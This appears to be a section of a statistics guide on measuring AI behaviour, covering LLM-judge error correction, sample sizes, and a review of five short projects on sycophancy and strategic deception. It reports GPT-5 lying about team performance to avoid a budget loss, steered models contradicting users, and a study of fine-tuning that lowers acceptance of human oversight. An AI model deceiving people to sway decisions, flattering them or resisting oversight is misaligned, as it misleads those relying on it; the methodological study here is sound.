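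A team that can schedule its looks at the data loses less statistical power than one that may look at any time. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) recommends group sequential tests, which come from clinical trials. With five planned looks, the version used in the paper requires a p-value below about 0.016 at each look. The method relies on a normal approximation, and the paper's experiments start with 600 items, so they don't show how well it works on small sets. Early stopping also saves the fewest items when two models perform similarly. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten benchmarks, notes that comparing such models may require almost the full benchmark.

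### When exploratory work can skip the correction

Some researchers object that correcting every test defeats the purpose of exploration. Suppose a team screens 20 steering settings, of which only one works, and a single uncorrected test would detect its effect 80% of the time. With a Bonferroni correction for 20 tests, that chance falls to about 41%. Without correction, the team would probably find the working setting along with about one false lead, and could test both on fresh prompts. The false lead would require only one extra test, whereas the team might never retest a working setting it had missed.

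This is a good argument if the team labels the screening as exploratory and runs the confirmation. The confirmation needs a correction only for the two settings that reach it. A team with many candidate settings can also screen with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results instead of the chance of any false positive. In Arawjo's simulations of yes-or-no data, Benjamini-Hochberg found the best condition 26.0% of the time, compared with 21.9% for Holm.

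The argument fails if nobody runs the confirmation, which is a risk in a two-week project. Readers may then repeat the best result without mentioning that it is unconfirmed. A team that runs out of time can still write "best of 20 settings, not yet confirmed", so that readers know to multiply the p-value by 20 and to expect a smaller effect than the one reported.

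## Errors made by the grader

The calculations so far treat every grade as correct. In the worked example, a grader marked 24 of the baseline's 80 replies as harmful, and the interval around 30% accounts for chance in which prompts the team wrote. If the grader is a judge (a language model that grades another model's answers), some of those 24 replies may be harmless, and the judge may have missed harmful ones among the other 56. If the team wrote 80 new prompts and used the same judge, its mistakes would tend to shift the rate in the same direction again. The interval therefore describes the share of replies this judge would mark as harmful, not the share that are harmful.

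### How a judge distorts a rate

A judge's sensitivity is the share of harmful replies that it marks as harmful. Its specificity is the share of harmless replies that it marks as harmless. If θ is the true rate of harmful replies, the judge flags a share θ × sensitivity correctly and a share (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity) by mistake. Adding the two and collecting the terms in θ gives

observed rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × θ + (1 − specificity)

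Suppose the true rate of harmful replies is 2%, and the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. Of 1,000 replies, 20 are harmful, and the judge flags 18 of them along with 49 of the 980 harmless ones. The observed rate is 6.7%, more than three times the true rate, and nearly three quarters of the flagged replies are harmless. The Wilson interval for 67 out of 1,000 runs from 5.3% to 8.4%, well above the true rate.

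This judge would flag about 5% of replies as harmful even if the model never gave a harmful one, so its raw verdicts can't show that a behaviour occurs less than 1% of the time, however many prompts a team uses.

The distortion is smaller at moderate rates, because missed harmful replies offset the false alarms. With these error rates, the two kinds of error cancel when the true rate is one third. An observed 30%, as in the worked example, corresponds to a true rate of 29.4%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) simulates a worse judge, with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, on tests of 1,000 items. Ordinary 95% intervals almost never contained the true rate, except at the few where the errors nearly cancelled.

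Solving the equation for θ gives a correction, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 and call the Rogan-Gladen estimator:

corrected rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the rare behaviour, the corrected rate is (0.067 − 0.05)/0.85, or 2%. But the team has to estimate the two error rates from hand-graded replies, and the interval has to include the uncertainty in those estimates. Suppose the 95% specificity comes from 100 harmless replies, five of which the judge flagged. Even with unlimited judged replies, the corrected rate would have a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, which is larger than the rate.

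The correction also can't recover defects the judge never flags. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of conversations with transaction agents in which the judge found no defects but human reviewers confirmed 23. When the observed defect rate is zero, the formula gives zero or a negative number.

### When a judge compares two models

If the judge has the same error rates for both models, the term (1 − specificity) cancels when one observed rate is subtracted from the other:

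observed difference = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true difference

The factor, known as Youden's J, is 0.85 for the judge above, so a true difference of 12.5 points would appear as 10.6. Two equally good models would still show no difference on average, so the judge's errors don't create false positives, but they make real differences harder to detect. If the variance of the differences stays about the same, a J of 0.85 raises the number of items needed by nearly 40%, and a J of 0.5 quadruples it.

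Error rates that differ between the two models are more dangerous. Suppose fine-tuning only shortens replies, leaving the true rate of harmful replies at 20%, and the judge is more likely to flag a long harmless reply than a short one. Its sensitivity is 90% for both models, but its specificity is 88% for the baseline and 95% for the fine-tuned model. The observed rates are then 27.6% and 22.0%, so fine-tuning appears to reduce harmful replies by 5.6 points.

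By Wang's rule of thumb for the variance, this false reduction would be statistically significant in about 21% of tests on 80 unrelated prompts and about 98% of tests on 1,000. The rate rises because the interval narrows around the wrong value as prompts are added.

An LLM judge's errors can reverse the ranking of two models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on MMLU-Pro questions with known answers. In biology, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but one judge's verdicts put it 12.7 points behind (95% interval 7.9 to 17.3). The judge's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, which means the judge could barely distinguish Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones.

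Applying one set of error rates to both models made this worse, putting Gemma 33 points behind. In mathematics, where the models were practically tied, the same judge's raw verdicts put Gemma 4.6 points behind, and the interval again excluded zero. The difference in J between the models was not significant in mathematics, so a check for unequal error rates would have given no clear warning. Correcting a comparison therefore requires hand grades for both models' replies.

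A judge's bias can also hide a real improvement. In a simulation by Arawjo, new instructions improved written feedback by 1.5 points out of 25 but also made it shorter, and the judge gave longer feedback higher scores. On 60 items, the judge's scores changed by −0.08 points, with an interval from −1.15 to 0.98.

### Judges that disagree with each other

A different judge, or the same judge with differently worded instructions, would often give a different rate. Messing's *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (April 2026) estimates how much each of these choices contributes to the uncertainty. In simplified form, the variance of a score is

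item variance / number of items + judge variance / number of judges + wording variance / number of wordings

Adding items reduces only the first term. An ordinary standard error leaves out the other two.

In one of Messing's applications, three judges graded 141 replies from four models to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, using several wordings of the instructions. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average score, and disagreement between judges about particular replies accounted for another 16.7%. The wording by itself accounted for less than 0.5%, but its effect on individual judges added 12.4%. In this application and another on political ideology, ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than corrected ones, so the error bars should have been roughly two to three times as long.

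Messing also drew samples from 4,676 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. Intervals based on one judge and one wording had reasonable coverage with 100 comparisons, but only 78% with 2,000. The corrected intervals' coverage stayed at 95% or above.

The "true" value in that test was the average over three judges and five wordings, not the human votes. The result shows that one judge's interval doesn't include the uncertainty from the choice of judge, but it doesn't show that the average across judges is correct. Messing treats correctness as a separate question that needs outside labels. Three judges are also too few to estimate precisely how much judges vary.

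Averaging over several judges is still worthwhile. On the safety benchmark, Messing projected that using three judges with three wordings each would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. In Chatbot Arena, averaging over judges and wordings raised agreement with individual human votes from 67.0% to 72.5% when the judges scored on a 1-to-5 scale. But averaging doesn't remove a bias that every judge shares, such as a preference for long answers.

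### Why high agreement is not enough

Researchers usually defend a judge by reporting its agreement with human graders on a small sample. A common measure is Cohen's κ, which is 0 when two graders agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Values from 0.61 to 0.80 conventionally count as "substantial" agreement, and higher values as "almost perfect".

Arawjo simulated judges with various amounts of bias and random noise, in comparisons with no true difference. For marks from 1 to 5, tests on the raw scores gave the most false positives when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90. This held for several measures of agreement, including a version of κ that gives more weight to large disagreements. The false-positive rate returned to 5% only when agreement exceeded 0.99.

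A likely reason is that random noise in a judge's grades lowers its agreement with people but also hides the effect of a bias. A judge with little noise can agree closely with people about which replies are better and still add a fraction of a point to every reply from one model, and a test will detect that small, steady shift. For yes-or-no grades, a higher κ did reduce the risk, but a κ of 0.81 still gave false positives about 37% of the time.

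These figures depend on the biases that Arawjo put into the simulation. Unbiased judges kept the false-positive rate at 5%, so the results show that agreement guarantees little, but they don't measure how often published findings are wrong.

In Arawjo's demonstration with real judges, six language models scored 860 essays on four topics by students learning English. The average of their scores had a κ of 0.66 with trained human raters on a random sample of 30 essays per topic. The models' scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.00019), but the human scores for all 860 essays did not (p = 0.47). The models overrated the essays on one topic by 0.15 points on average and underrated those on another by 0.06. Arawjo chose the topics because their human scores were nearly equal, so this is a clear example of the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

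The p-value was 0.31 after a correction based on the 120 human-scored essays. Arawjo repeated the analysis with 300 random samples of essays, and the corrected test was significant in 5.0% of them.

### Prediction-powered inference

The correction Arawjo used is prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed for combining many machine predictions with a few trusted measurements. For a rate of harmful replies, it works as follows:

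1. The judge grades every reply.
2. People grade a random subset without seeing the judge's verdicts.
3. On that subset, the team subtracts the human grade from the judge's grade for each reply and averages the results. This is the judge's average error.
4. The team takes the judge's rate on the remaining replies and subtracts the average error.

Suppose a judge grades 1,100 replies and people grade a random 100 of them. The judge flags 24% of the other 1,000 as harmful. Of the 100, the judge flags 25 and people flag 20, with 17 flagged by both, so the judge has eight false alarms and three misses. On those 100, it overstates the harmful rate by (8 − 3)/100, or 5 percentage points. Subtracting this from 24% gives a corrected rate of 19%.

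The variance of the corrected rate has two parts, one for the judge's average error and one for its rate on the remaining replies:

standard error = √(variance of the errors / 100 + variance of the judge's grades / 1,000)

The variance of the errors is 11/100 − 0.05², or 0.1075, and the variance of the judge's grades is 0.24 × 0.76, or 0.182. The standard error is 3.5 points.

A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge a weight, λ:

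corrected rate = human rate + λ × (judge's rate on the 1,000 − judge's rate on the 100)

Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 leaves the judge out. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the judge is biased. The variance here is lowest when λ is about 0.58.

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
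| Judge's grades only (1,000 replies) | 24.0% | 21.4% to 26.6% |
| Human grades only (100 replies) | 20.0% | 12.2% to 27.8% |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 1 | 19.0% | 12.0% to 26.0% |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 0.58 | 19.4% | 13.5% to 25.3% |

The judge's own interval is the narrowest but leaves out its errors. Adding 1,000 judged replies to the 100 human grades gives about the same precision as 177 human grades would alone. This number comes from a formula that Arawjo recommends for planning:

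effective human grades = n / (1 − ρ² × (1 − n/N))

Here n is the number of human grades, N is the total number of replies, and ρ is the correlation between the judge's grades and the human ones. In the example, ρ² is 0.48. Arawjo advises aiming for a value of at least 0.4 and not using the judge if the value is below about 0.2.

A good judge can fall near that lower limit when the behaviour is rare. For a judge with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, ρ² is about 0.72 when the true rate is 30% but only 0.23 when it is 2%, because most flagged replies are false alarms at the lower rate.

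To compare two models, people should grade both models' replies to the same random prompts so that the team can apply the method to the paired differences. This accounts for differences in the grader's error rates between the models, but the estimate can still be wrong. In Fiedler's biology comparison, PPI++ put the right model ahead but estimated its lead at 14.9 points, with an interval of 5.9 to 23.7, when the true difference was 4.8.

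### How few human grades are enough

In large samples, PPI++ is never less precise than the human grades alone. In small samples it can be less precise, because it estimates λ, the weight given to the judge's grades, from the same few human grades. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) proved in *No Free Lunch* that PPI++ is more precise than the human grades alone only if the correlation between the judge's grades and the human grades exceeds a threshold that depends on the number of human grades.

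Eyre and Madras (2024), in *Regression for the Mean*, used PPI++ to estimate how often language models refuse requests, with 1,000 judged replies and small numbers of human grades. Compared with using human grades alone, PPI++ reduced the error by about 30% for some models but increased it by as much as 20% for others. They suspect that PPI++ does badly when the judge gives nearly every reply the same grade, which is typical when the behaviour is rare. Shrinking λ towards zero solved much of the problem.

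Arawjo's software gives no corrected results with fewer than 15 human grades per model, and Arawjo recommends at least 30. Even 30 can be too few for a rare behaviour. If 2% of replies are truly harmful, a random sample of 30 contains no harmful ones 55% of the time, and such a sample can't be used to estimate the judge's sensitivity.

When the judge agrees with the human grades on all 30 replies, the method estimates the judge's error as exactly zero, although the rule of three allows an error rate of up to 10%. Arawjo suggests adding two invented replies to the human-graded set, one false alarm and one miss, and disclosing that they were added.

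The human-graded replies have to be a random sample, and the team can't reuse the ones it looked at while improving the judge's instructions. A judge adjusted to fit those replies will make fewer mistakes on them than on the rest, so the correction will be too small.

### When to grade everything by hand

For a set of 50 to 100 answers, grading everything by hand is usually simpler and more precise. If people grade 30 of 80 replies and ρ² is 0.5, the formula gives the equivalent of 44 human grades. Grading the other 50 gives the full 80 and makes the correction unnecessary. In the worked example, one person spending a minute on each reply could grade all 160 replies from the two models in under three hours, which is less time than it would take to build and check a judge.

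A judge is more useful when there are thousands of replies, but even then it may add little. Lee and colleagues worked out when the Rogan-Gladen correction, with unlimited judged replies, gives a more precise estimate than the same human grades alone. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, the correction is more precise only when the true rate is between 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough for this at any true rate, though one judge was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

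Human graders also make mistakes, and the formulas for sensitivity and specificity apply to them too. The team can measure how often people disagree by having a second person grade some of the replies. If they disagree often, the team needs a clearer definition of harm before it grades the rest, since neither a judge nor a correction can supply one. The team should also shuffle the two models' replies together and hide which model wrote each, so that a grader who hopes the change worked can't favour the changed model.

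## Which differences in quick alignment projects stand out from noise

Researchers often publish short projects on model behaviour as blog posts, course submissions or application tasks, with rates based on a few dozen prompts. This section examines five that study sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or deception. They are every project report opened after five web searches on sycophancy, deception and awareness of being tested, whatever its results. Their results range from clear to uninformative, but five reports found this way can't show how often quick projects are right.

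### When a small set is enough

Suppose one model lies in none of 10 conversations, and another lies in 5 of 10 different conversations. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.03, so 10 conversations per model are enough to show a difference this large.

They say much less about its size. For two separate groups, Newcombe's method builds an interval for the difference d = p₁ − p₂ from the Wilson limits of each rate (l for lower, u for upper):

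lower limit = d − √((p₁ − l₁)² + (u₂ − p₂)²)

upper limit = d + √((u₁ − p₁)² + (p₂ − l₂)²)

The Wilson limits are 24% and 76% for 5 out of 10, and 0% and 28% for 0 out of 10. The 50-point difference therefore has an interval of 12 to 76 points.

Now suppose the rates are 30% and 40%, on 50 items each. The p-value is 0.40 and the interval for the difference runs from −9 to 28 points, so even with five times as many items, we can't tell which model's true rate is higher.

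When one of two equally sized groups has no occurrences, the other needs five or six for the difference to be significant, almost regardless of group size. Five are enough with 10 or 20 items per group, and six with 50 or 100. This assumes that the items are unrelated.

### Five short projects

*Write-up of a recent research sprint looking at factors influencing strategic deception* tested whether models lie more readily to avoid a loss than to make a gain. OpenAI's GPT-5 played an analyst reporting its team's performance before a budget decision. The true figure was 71.3%, but only a report of at least 90% would lead to a favourable decision. The team's current budget was $3 million, and the proposed budget varied from nothing to $6 million.

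*Sycophancy Steering* (2026), an application task for the alignment research training programme MATS, aimed to stop a small reasoning model from agreeing with plausible misconceptions, such as "glass is a slow-moving liquid". The steering vector was the difference between the model's activations when its reply began with "Actually" and when it began with "Yes".

*Can Reasoning Models Think Their Way Out of Sycophancy?* came from a course by BlueDot Impact, which teaches AI safety. Two reasoning models, one built on Qwen and one on Llama, answered moral dilemmas with yes or no. The user then took the opposite view and asked again, and the response counted as sycophantic if the model changed its answer.

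*emergent sycophancy* fine-tuned models on replies rewritten to be warmer or colder, or to include compliments or emojis. Each model then talked to a simulated user who became increasingly deluded.

Alexis Wang audited the ELEPHANT benchmark during a five-week sprint (*Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, 2026). The benchmark gives a model a moral conflict from Reddit and a second version told from the other person's side. The model counts as sycophantic if it sides with the narrator both times.

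| Project | Items | Answers per item in each condition | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception sprint | 1 scenario at 13 budget levels | 50 | Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a manual check of some answers |
| *Sycophancy Steering* | 38 misconceptions, 20 true statements | 1 | The author |
| BlueDot project | 52 dilemmas | 27 pairs | Change in the yes-or-no answer |
| *emergent sycophancy* | 9 conversation scripts | 15 | GPT-4.1, then GPT-5 on one run of each |
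| Alexis Wang | Reddit posts and rewritten versions | Not in the published summary | The model's own verdicts |

The next table sorts the main results. An interval marked "at widest" is calculated from the least favourable set of individual answers that would give the published totals.

| Comparison | Reported rates | Difference and 95% interval (points) | p-value | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
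| Lies to avoid a $3 million loss vs to gain $3 million | 64% vs 20% | 44 (25 to 59) | under 0.001 | Clear for this scenario |
| Steered vs baseline: declines to agree with misconceptions | 38 vs 26 of 38 | 32 (14 to 46) | 0.0005 | Clear |
| Steered vs baseline: declines to agree with true statements | 11 vs 0 of 20 | 55 (26 to 74) | 0.001 | Clear |
| Changed answers, Qwen-based vs Llama-based model | 31.2% vs 11.9% | 19 (4 to 35 at widest) | 0.02 or less | Clear |
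| Steered vs baseline: correct about misconceptions | 32 vs 23 of 38 | 24 (0 to 45 at widest) | 0.004 to 0.08 | Borderline |
| Steered vs baseline: corrects itself after a forced "Yes" | 17 vs 9 of 38 | 21 (−5 to 45 at widest) | 0.008 to 0.17 | Borderline |
| Steered vs baseline: declines to agree, in French | 4 vs 2 of 10 | 20 (−29 to 62 at widest) | 0.5 or more | Uninformative |
| Steered vs baseline: declines to agree, in Chinese | 6 vs 7 of 10 | −10 (−57 to 40 at widest) | 1 | Uninformative |
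| Warm vs ordinary fine-tuning | Charts only | | | Undecidable from the text |
| DeepSeek V3 vs R1, moral sycophancy | 66% vs 49% | 17 | | Undecidable from the summary |

### The clear results

At every amount the post lists, GPT-5 lied more often to avoid a loss than to make an equal gain. The counts below come from the post's rounded percentages.

| Amount at stake | Lies to avoid a loss | Lies to make a gain | Difference and 95% interval (points) |
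|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 14 of 50 | 1 of 50 | 26 (12 to 40) |
| $1.5 million | 20 of 50 | 6 of 50 | 28 (11 to 43) |
| $2 million | 22 of 50 | 7 of 50 | 30 (12 to 45) |
| $2.5 million | 30 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 40 (21 to 55) |
| $3 million | 32 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 44 (25 to 59) |

Each difference remains significant after a Bonferroni correction for all five. The sprint also had good controls. GPT-5 never lied when the budget stayed the same. When it stood to lose everything but had no reason to think its report would affect the decision, it lied in 0 of 50 answers, compared with 32 of 50 when it faced the same loss and the report did matter. This is strong evidence that GPT-5 lied to influence the budget.

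The data only partly support the post's other claim, that lying increases smoothly with the amount at stake. The overall rise is well beyond chance, but the step from 40% to 44% has an interval of −15 to 22 points, so the rise could be smooth or happen in a few jumps.

All the answers come from one scenario, so the sample size is one for a claim about how GPT-5 behaves when it might lose something. No formula can estimate from a single scenario how the gap would vary between scenarios. The author lists this limitation first. The 13 budget levels took 650 answers. The same number could have covered 13 scenarios, each with 25 answers to one loss and 25 to a matching gain.

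In *Sycophancy Steering*, both models answered the same prompts, so the right test is McNemar's. The post gives only totals, but in two cases these are enough to work out how many prompts changed in each direction. The baseline agreed with 12 of the 38 misconceptions and the steered model agreed with none, so 12 prompts changed in favour of steering and none changed against it. The baseline never refused to agree with a true statement, so all 11 of the steered model's refusals there were new.

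The second of these results matters more. The author concludes from the true statements that steering made the model contradict users whether they were right or wrong, and 20 control prompts were enough to support this. Testing hundreds more misconceptions would not have revealed the problem, because steering looks like a complete success on those alone.

The difference between the two models in the BlueDot post stands out from noise, even though the post gives no rates for individual dilemmas. Each model had about 1,400 chances to change its answer, and treating these as independent gives the Qwen-based model's rate a standard error of 1.2 points. That figure greatly understates the uncertainty in a claim about other dilemmas, because some dilemmas produced a change every time and others never did.

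The standard errors would be largest if every dilemma had a rate of either 0% or 100% for each model. They would be 6.4 and 4.5 points, the same as if each model had answered each dilemma once, and the standard error of the difference would be 7.8 points. With the t multiplier for 52 dilemmas, the interval for the difference would run from 4 to 35 points. It could include zero only if the dilemmas that sway one model tended not to sway the other.

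### Borderline results and missing pairs

Steering also raised the number of correct replies to misconceptions from 23 to 32. If it corrected nine wrong replies and made no correct ones wrong, the exact McNemar p-value is 0.004. If it corrected 15 and made six wrong, the net gain is the same but the p-value is 0.08. The result is significant if steering made no more than four correct replies wrong.

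The same problem affects the test in which the author forced each reply to begin with "Yes" and counted how often the model then corrected itself. The rise from 9 corrections without steering to 17 with it is significant only if at most two of the original 9 prompts stopped producing a correction under steering. This result matters to the author's claim that steering affects the model's reasoning and doesn't just suppress the word "Yes".

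The post's public repository includes the manual gradings, so anyone could probably work out the pairs in a few minutes. It would have been enough for the post to report how many prompts changed in each direction.

### Differences the tests were too small to measure

*Sycophancy Steering* also tested 10 prompts translated into French and Chinese, and found that steering transferred partly to French and failed in Chinese. This rests on a gain of two prompts in French and a loss of one in Chinese. Neither change is distinguishable from zero, whichever individual prompts changed, and the difference between the two changes is no better supported. The prompts could be useful for spotting garbled output, but they are too few to compare rates.

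The BlueDot project tested five ways of reducing sycophancy by changing a model's internal activations or weights. All five showed large effects in pilots with 15 to 29 answers, but the effects collapsed at about 130 answers. The author concludes that steering tests with fewer than 30 answers are unreliable.

Chance alone doesn't easily explain a fall of 15 points or more in all five pilots. With no true effect and 20 answers in each group, a fall that large would appear in roughly 15% of pilots. One among five would be unsurprising, but five out of five suggests a further cause, such as choosing the steering strength or the dilemmas using the same few answers that measured the fall.

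The larger tests don't show that steering fails, either. The two best methods reduced sycophancy by about 5 to 7 points, which the author describes as too weak to be significant. If the baseline rate was 31% and each group had 130 independent answers, the interval around a 6-point reduction would be about −5 to 17 points. But there were only 52 dilemmas, so some of the answers must be repeats. Detecting a true 6-point reduction with 80% power would take about 470 unrelated dilemmas, even in a paired test.

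The project's main finding is also a claim of no effect. The models' descriptions of their own personalities did not predict their sycophancy. The correlations between agreeableness and changed answers were about −0.02. If those correlations were computed across the 27 combinations of settings, as the design suggests, the 95% interval is about −0.40 to 0.36, so a moderate relationship in either direction is still possible.

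### Results that need more numbers

*Emergent sycophancy* treats the nine conversation scripts as the independent units, although each ran 15 times. It reports that the effect of emojis was well within the margin of error. It describes the effects of warm and cold training as noticeable, but shows the scores only in charts.

With nine scripts, a sign test gives a p-value of 0.004 if the warm model does worse on all nine, 0.04 if it does worse on eight, and 0.18 if it does worse on seven. A t-test on the nine differences could reliably detect only effects of about 1.1 standard deviations or more. A list of the nine differences for each model would be enough to classify the result.

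The summary of Alexis Wang's project gives the two sycophancy rates but not the number of posts. The 17-point gap between them would be significant with about 33 posts if both models judged the same ones and the usual rule of thumb for paired variance holds. If they judged separate sets, each model would need about 64. A reader who finds the number in the full report can check whether the gap is significant.

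The audit also found that 52% of the rewritten posts had lost important details. Using only faithful rewrites reduced the measured sycophancy rate by 13 points, which is most of the gap between the two models. A confidence interval on the original rate would not have shown that error.

### A paired design with a null test

Kaplan's disposition-drift study of October 2026 shows how a small project can check its own error bars. It tests whether fine-tuning on subtly harmful medical advice makes a model more self-interested, less accepting of human oversight or more willing to help with harmful requests. The first two measures use the question sets described earlier, and the third uses 35 separate requests. The main comparison is with the same model fine-tuned on correct advice, which separates the effect of harmful content from the effect of fine-tuning in general.

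For the null test, every version of each model answered every prompt twice. The 95% interval for the difference in self-interest between the two samples excluded zero for 2 of the 40 versions, the number expected by chance. It excluded zero for one version on oversight and for none on harmful requests. The two samples typically differed by about 3 points on self-interest, so a 3-point difference between two models is weak evidence that they really differ.

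The null test can't detect an error that affects both samples equally, such as a biased judge. It also missed differences between servers, where the same unmodified model gave results up to about 3 points apart. Some of Kaplan's comparisons are between results from different servers.

A preliminary run suggested that the share of self-interest answers that counted as aligned had dropped by about 18 points, with an interval of roughly 7 to 30. Kaplan then wrote new questions for the dimensions that had moved most, and the drop on the new questions was 12 points (8 to 17). Some shrinkage is normal when the largest effect is chosen for retesting. Because of the new questions, the first estimate was not the one published.

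The most surprising result came from switching off the Qwen model's step-by-step reasoning. With reasoning on, the model trained on 75% harmful answers had a self-interest score within 3 points of the control's, a fairly precise finding of no change. The same model scored 30 points lower than the control when reasoning was off. Adding more questions would have made the first result more precise but would not have revealed this difference.

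### The dispute over rigour

*Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, by the alignment researcher Ethan Perez, advises new researchers to reduce uncertainty as fast as possible, starting with 10 to 100 messages in a chat window and moving to slower methods only if necessary. In *My Research Process: Key Mindsets*, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda accepts case studies during exploration but wants more quantitative evidence once a researcher is testing a hypothesis. He recommends that any cases used at that stage be a random sample, because it is easy to cherry-pick without noticing.

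Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lessons from a Chimp* that research on AI scheming (the covert pursuit of misaligned goals) is repeating the mistakes of research on ape language. In the 1960s and 1970s, researchers taught chimpanzees to sign and recorded their most impressive feats, such as Washoe signing "water bird" at the sight of a swan, without estimating how often such combinations would occur by chance. When Herb Terrace analysed every recorded exchange with a chimpanzee called Nim, he found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting the signs.

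Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute criticise scheming research for relying on anecdotes, often lacking hypotheses and control conditions, having weak theory, and exaggerating its findings. They also object to using perfect behaviour as the null hypothesis, since any model will sometimes fail through randomness or confusion. For example, one study of cheating at chess counted unexpected moves as possible hacks, although the model may have just played badly.

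Perez disagrees with Summerfield and colleagues mostly about what a researcher may claim after the quick phase. Perez advises using at least 300 examples for a clean signal and expects a paper to need further experiments before publication. Summerfield and colleagues accept that early release is sometimes justified when models change every few months, but think the field has moved too far towards speed.

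Small samples can be enough in quick projects when the effects are large. The deception sprint and the steering project both found clear differences, of 32 to 55 points, with 20 to 50 answers per condition. But the steering project also compared languages on 10 prompts, too few to detect anything but an enormous difference. Each comparison therefore needs its own justification for a small sample, and one large effect doesn't make a project's smaller effects more credible.

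Another defence is that a pilot only has to choose the next experiment. The pilots in the BlueDot project did this badly, because all five methods passed and none of their effects held up in larger tests. The process as a whole still worked, because the author ran those tests and published the failures. If the course had ended a week earlier, the pilot results might have been the final ones. Kaplan's preliminary run was a better use of a pilot, because it narrowed seven dimensions to two, which were then tested on new questions.

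There is also a good argument that validity matters more than sampling error. The steering project's true statements, the ELEPHANT rewrites and Kaplan's reasoning setting all changed the conclusion in ways no one could have predicted from a confidence interval. The BlueDot author also found that a program trained on the model's activations seemed to predict when the model would change its answer, but knowing only which dilemma the model was answering predicted this almost as well.

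Most of *Lessons from a Chimp* is about validity too, so the argument doesn't count against the paper. The argument also isn't a reason to leave out the interval, which takes minutes to compute. In three of these four cases, the researcher also needed enough data to see that the control or the new setting had made a difference.

Whether loose claims mislead readers is harder to test with five posts, because it depends on what readers later repeat. All five authors qualify their findings, and the deception sprint's author calls the results from newer models inconclusive because Claude Sonnet 4.6 often remarked that the scenario looked artificial. Summerfield and colleagues point out that such caveats don't stop others from citing preliminary work as firm evidence. The steering post's author writes in the summary that the effect "fails in Chinese", and a reader who repeats those words will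 probably leave out that the test used 10 prompts. Readers are less likely to drop the number if it is in the same sentence as the claim.

As in the discussion of emergent misalignment, showing that a behaviour exists takes less data than estimating its rate, and Nanda makes an exception for claims that a behaviour exists. Summerfield and colleagues reply that a single case can't establish a tendency because it may be a fluke, as when a tennis player wrongly calls one serve out.

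Summerfield and colleagues argue that the importance of an outcome shouldn't change how anyone assesses the evidence for it, so the possibility of catastrophe doesn't justify accepting weaker evidence of scheming. High stakes can justify acting on a probability of 20%, but they don't raise that probability. They are also a reason to run larger tests. Kaplan notes that a safety monitor should aim for more than 80% power if a miss is the worse error, which requires more questions.

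### A two-week plan with 1,000 model calls

Suppose the team in the worked example has two more weeks and 1,000 model calls to test whether its fine-tuning reduces harmful replies in new scenarios. The target difference is 10 points, because the team would adopt the change for a reduction of that size.

The main test should get most of the calls. The table compares four ways to use 800 calls, 400 for each model. As in the worked example, the difference between single answers has a variance of 0.259, and the correlation within templates is 0.2. The table also assumes that half of each model's variance is prediction noise. The last column accounts for the number of templates.

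| Templates × variants × answers | Standard error of the difference (points) | Minimum detectable effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 × 5 × 5 | 6.4 | 19 |
| 50 × 2 × 4 | 4.2 | 12 |
| 100 × 2 × 2 | 3.3 | 9 |
| 200 × 2 × 1 | 2.8 | 8 |

Reusing 16 templates would waste most of the budget. Two hundred templates would give the most precise result, but at 10 minutes each they would take 33 hours to write. One hundred take about 17 hours and give the test roughly 85% power to detect a 10-point reduction. The full plan is:

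1. **Days 1 and 2, 100 calls.** Explore on the old prompts. Choose which version of the fine-tuned model to test, and settle the definition of a harmful reply.
2. **Days 3 to 5, no calls.** Write 100 new templates with two variants each, using ideas from several people. Also write 50 harmless requests that sound dangerous. Record the primary comparison, the test and the number of items.
3. **Day 6, 900 calls.** Ask each model every new prompt twice, in two separate runs. Ask each model the 50 harmless requests once.
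4. **Days 7 to 9.** Shuffle the replies, hide which model wrote them and grade them by hand, which takes about 15 hours at a minute each. A second person grades 100 of them.
5. **Day 10.** Analyse the results and write them up.

The primary comparison is between the two models' harmful-reply rates on the new templates. For each template, the team averages each model's four grades and subtracts one average from the other. A paired t-test on the 100 differences gives the p-value and the confidence interval.

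The same two runs also provide Kaplan's null test, in which the team compares each model's rate in the first run with its rate in the second. If the two rates differ by more than about 6 points, something probably changed between the runs, such as the model version or the settings, and the team should find out what before looking at the primary comparison.

The harmless requests serve the same purpose as the true statements in the steering project. They show whether the new model refuses more of everything. If the baseline answers all 50, the new model must refuse at least six for the difference to be significant on an exact McNemar test. The test then has about 80% power to detect a refusal rate of 15%, so a nonsignificant result would rule out only a large increase in refusals.

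If the rate of harmful replies falls from 30% to 18%, the team could write, "On 100 new scenarios, the fine-tuned model's rate of harmful replies was 12 percentage points lower than the baseline's (95% interval 5 to 19)." If the rate falls by only 3 points, the team could write, "We found no clear reduction on 100 new scenarios; the data are compatible with anything from a 4-point increase to a 10-point reduction."
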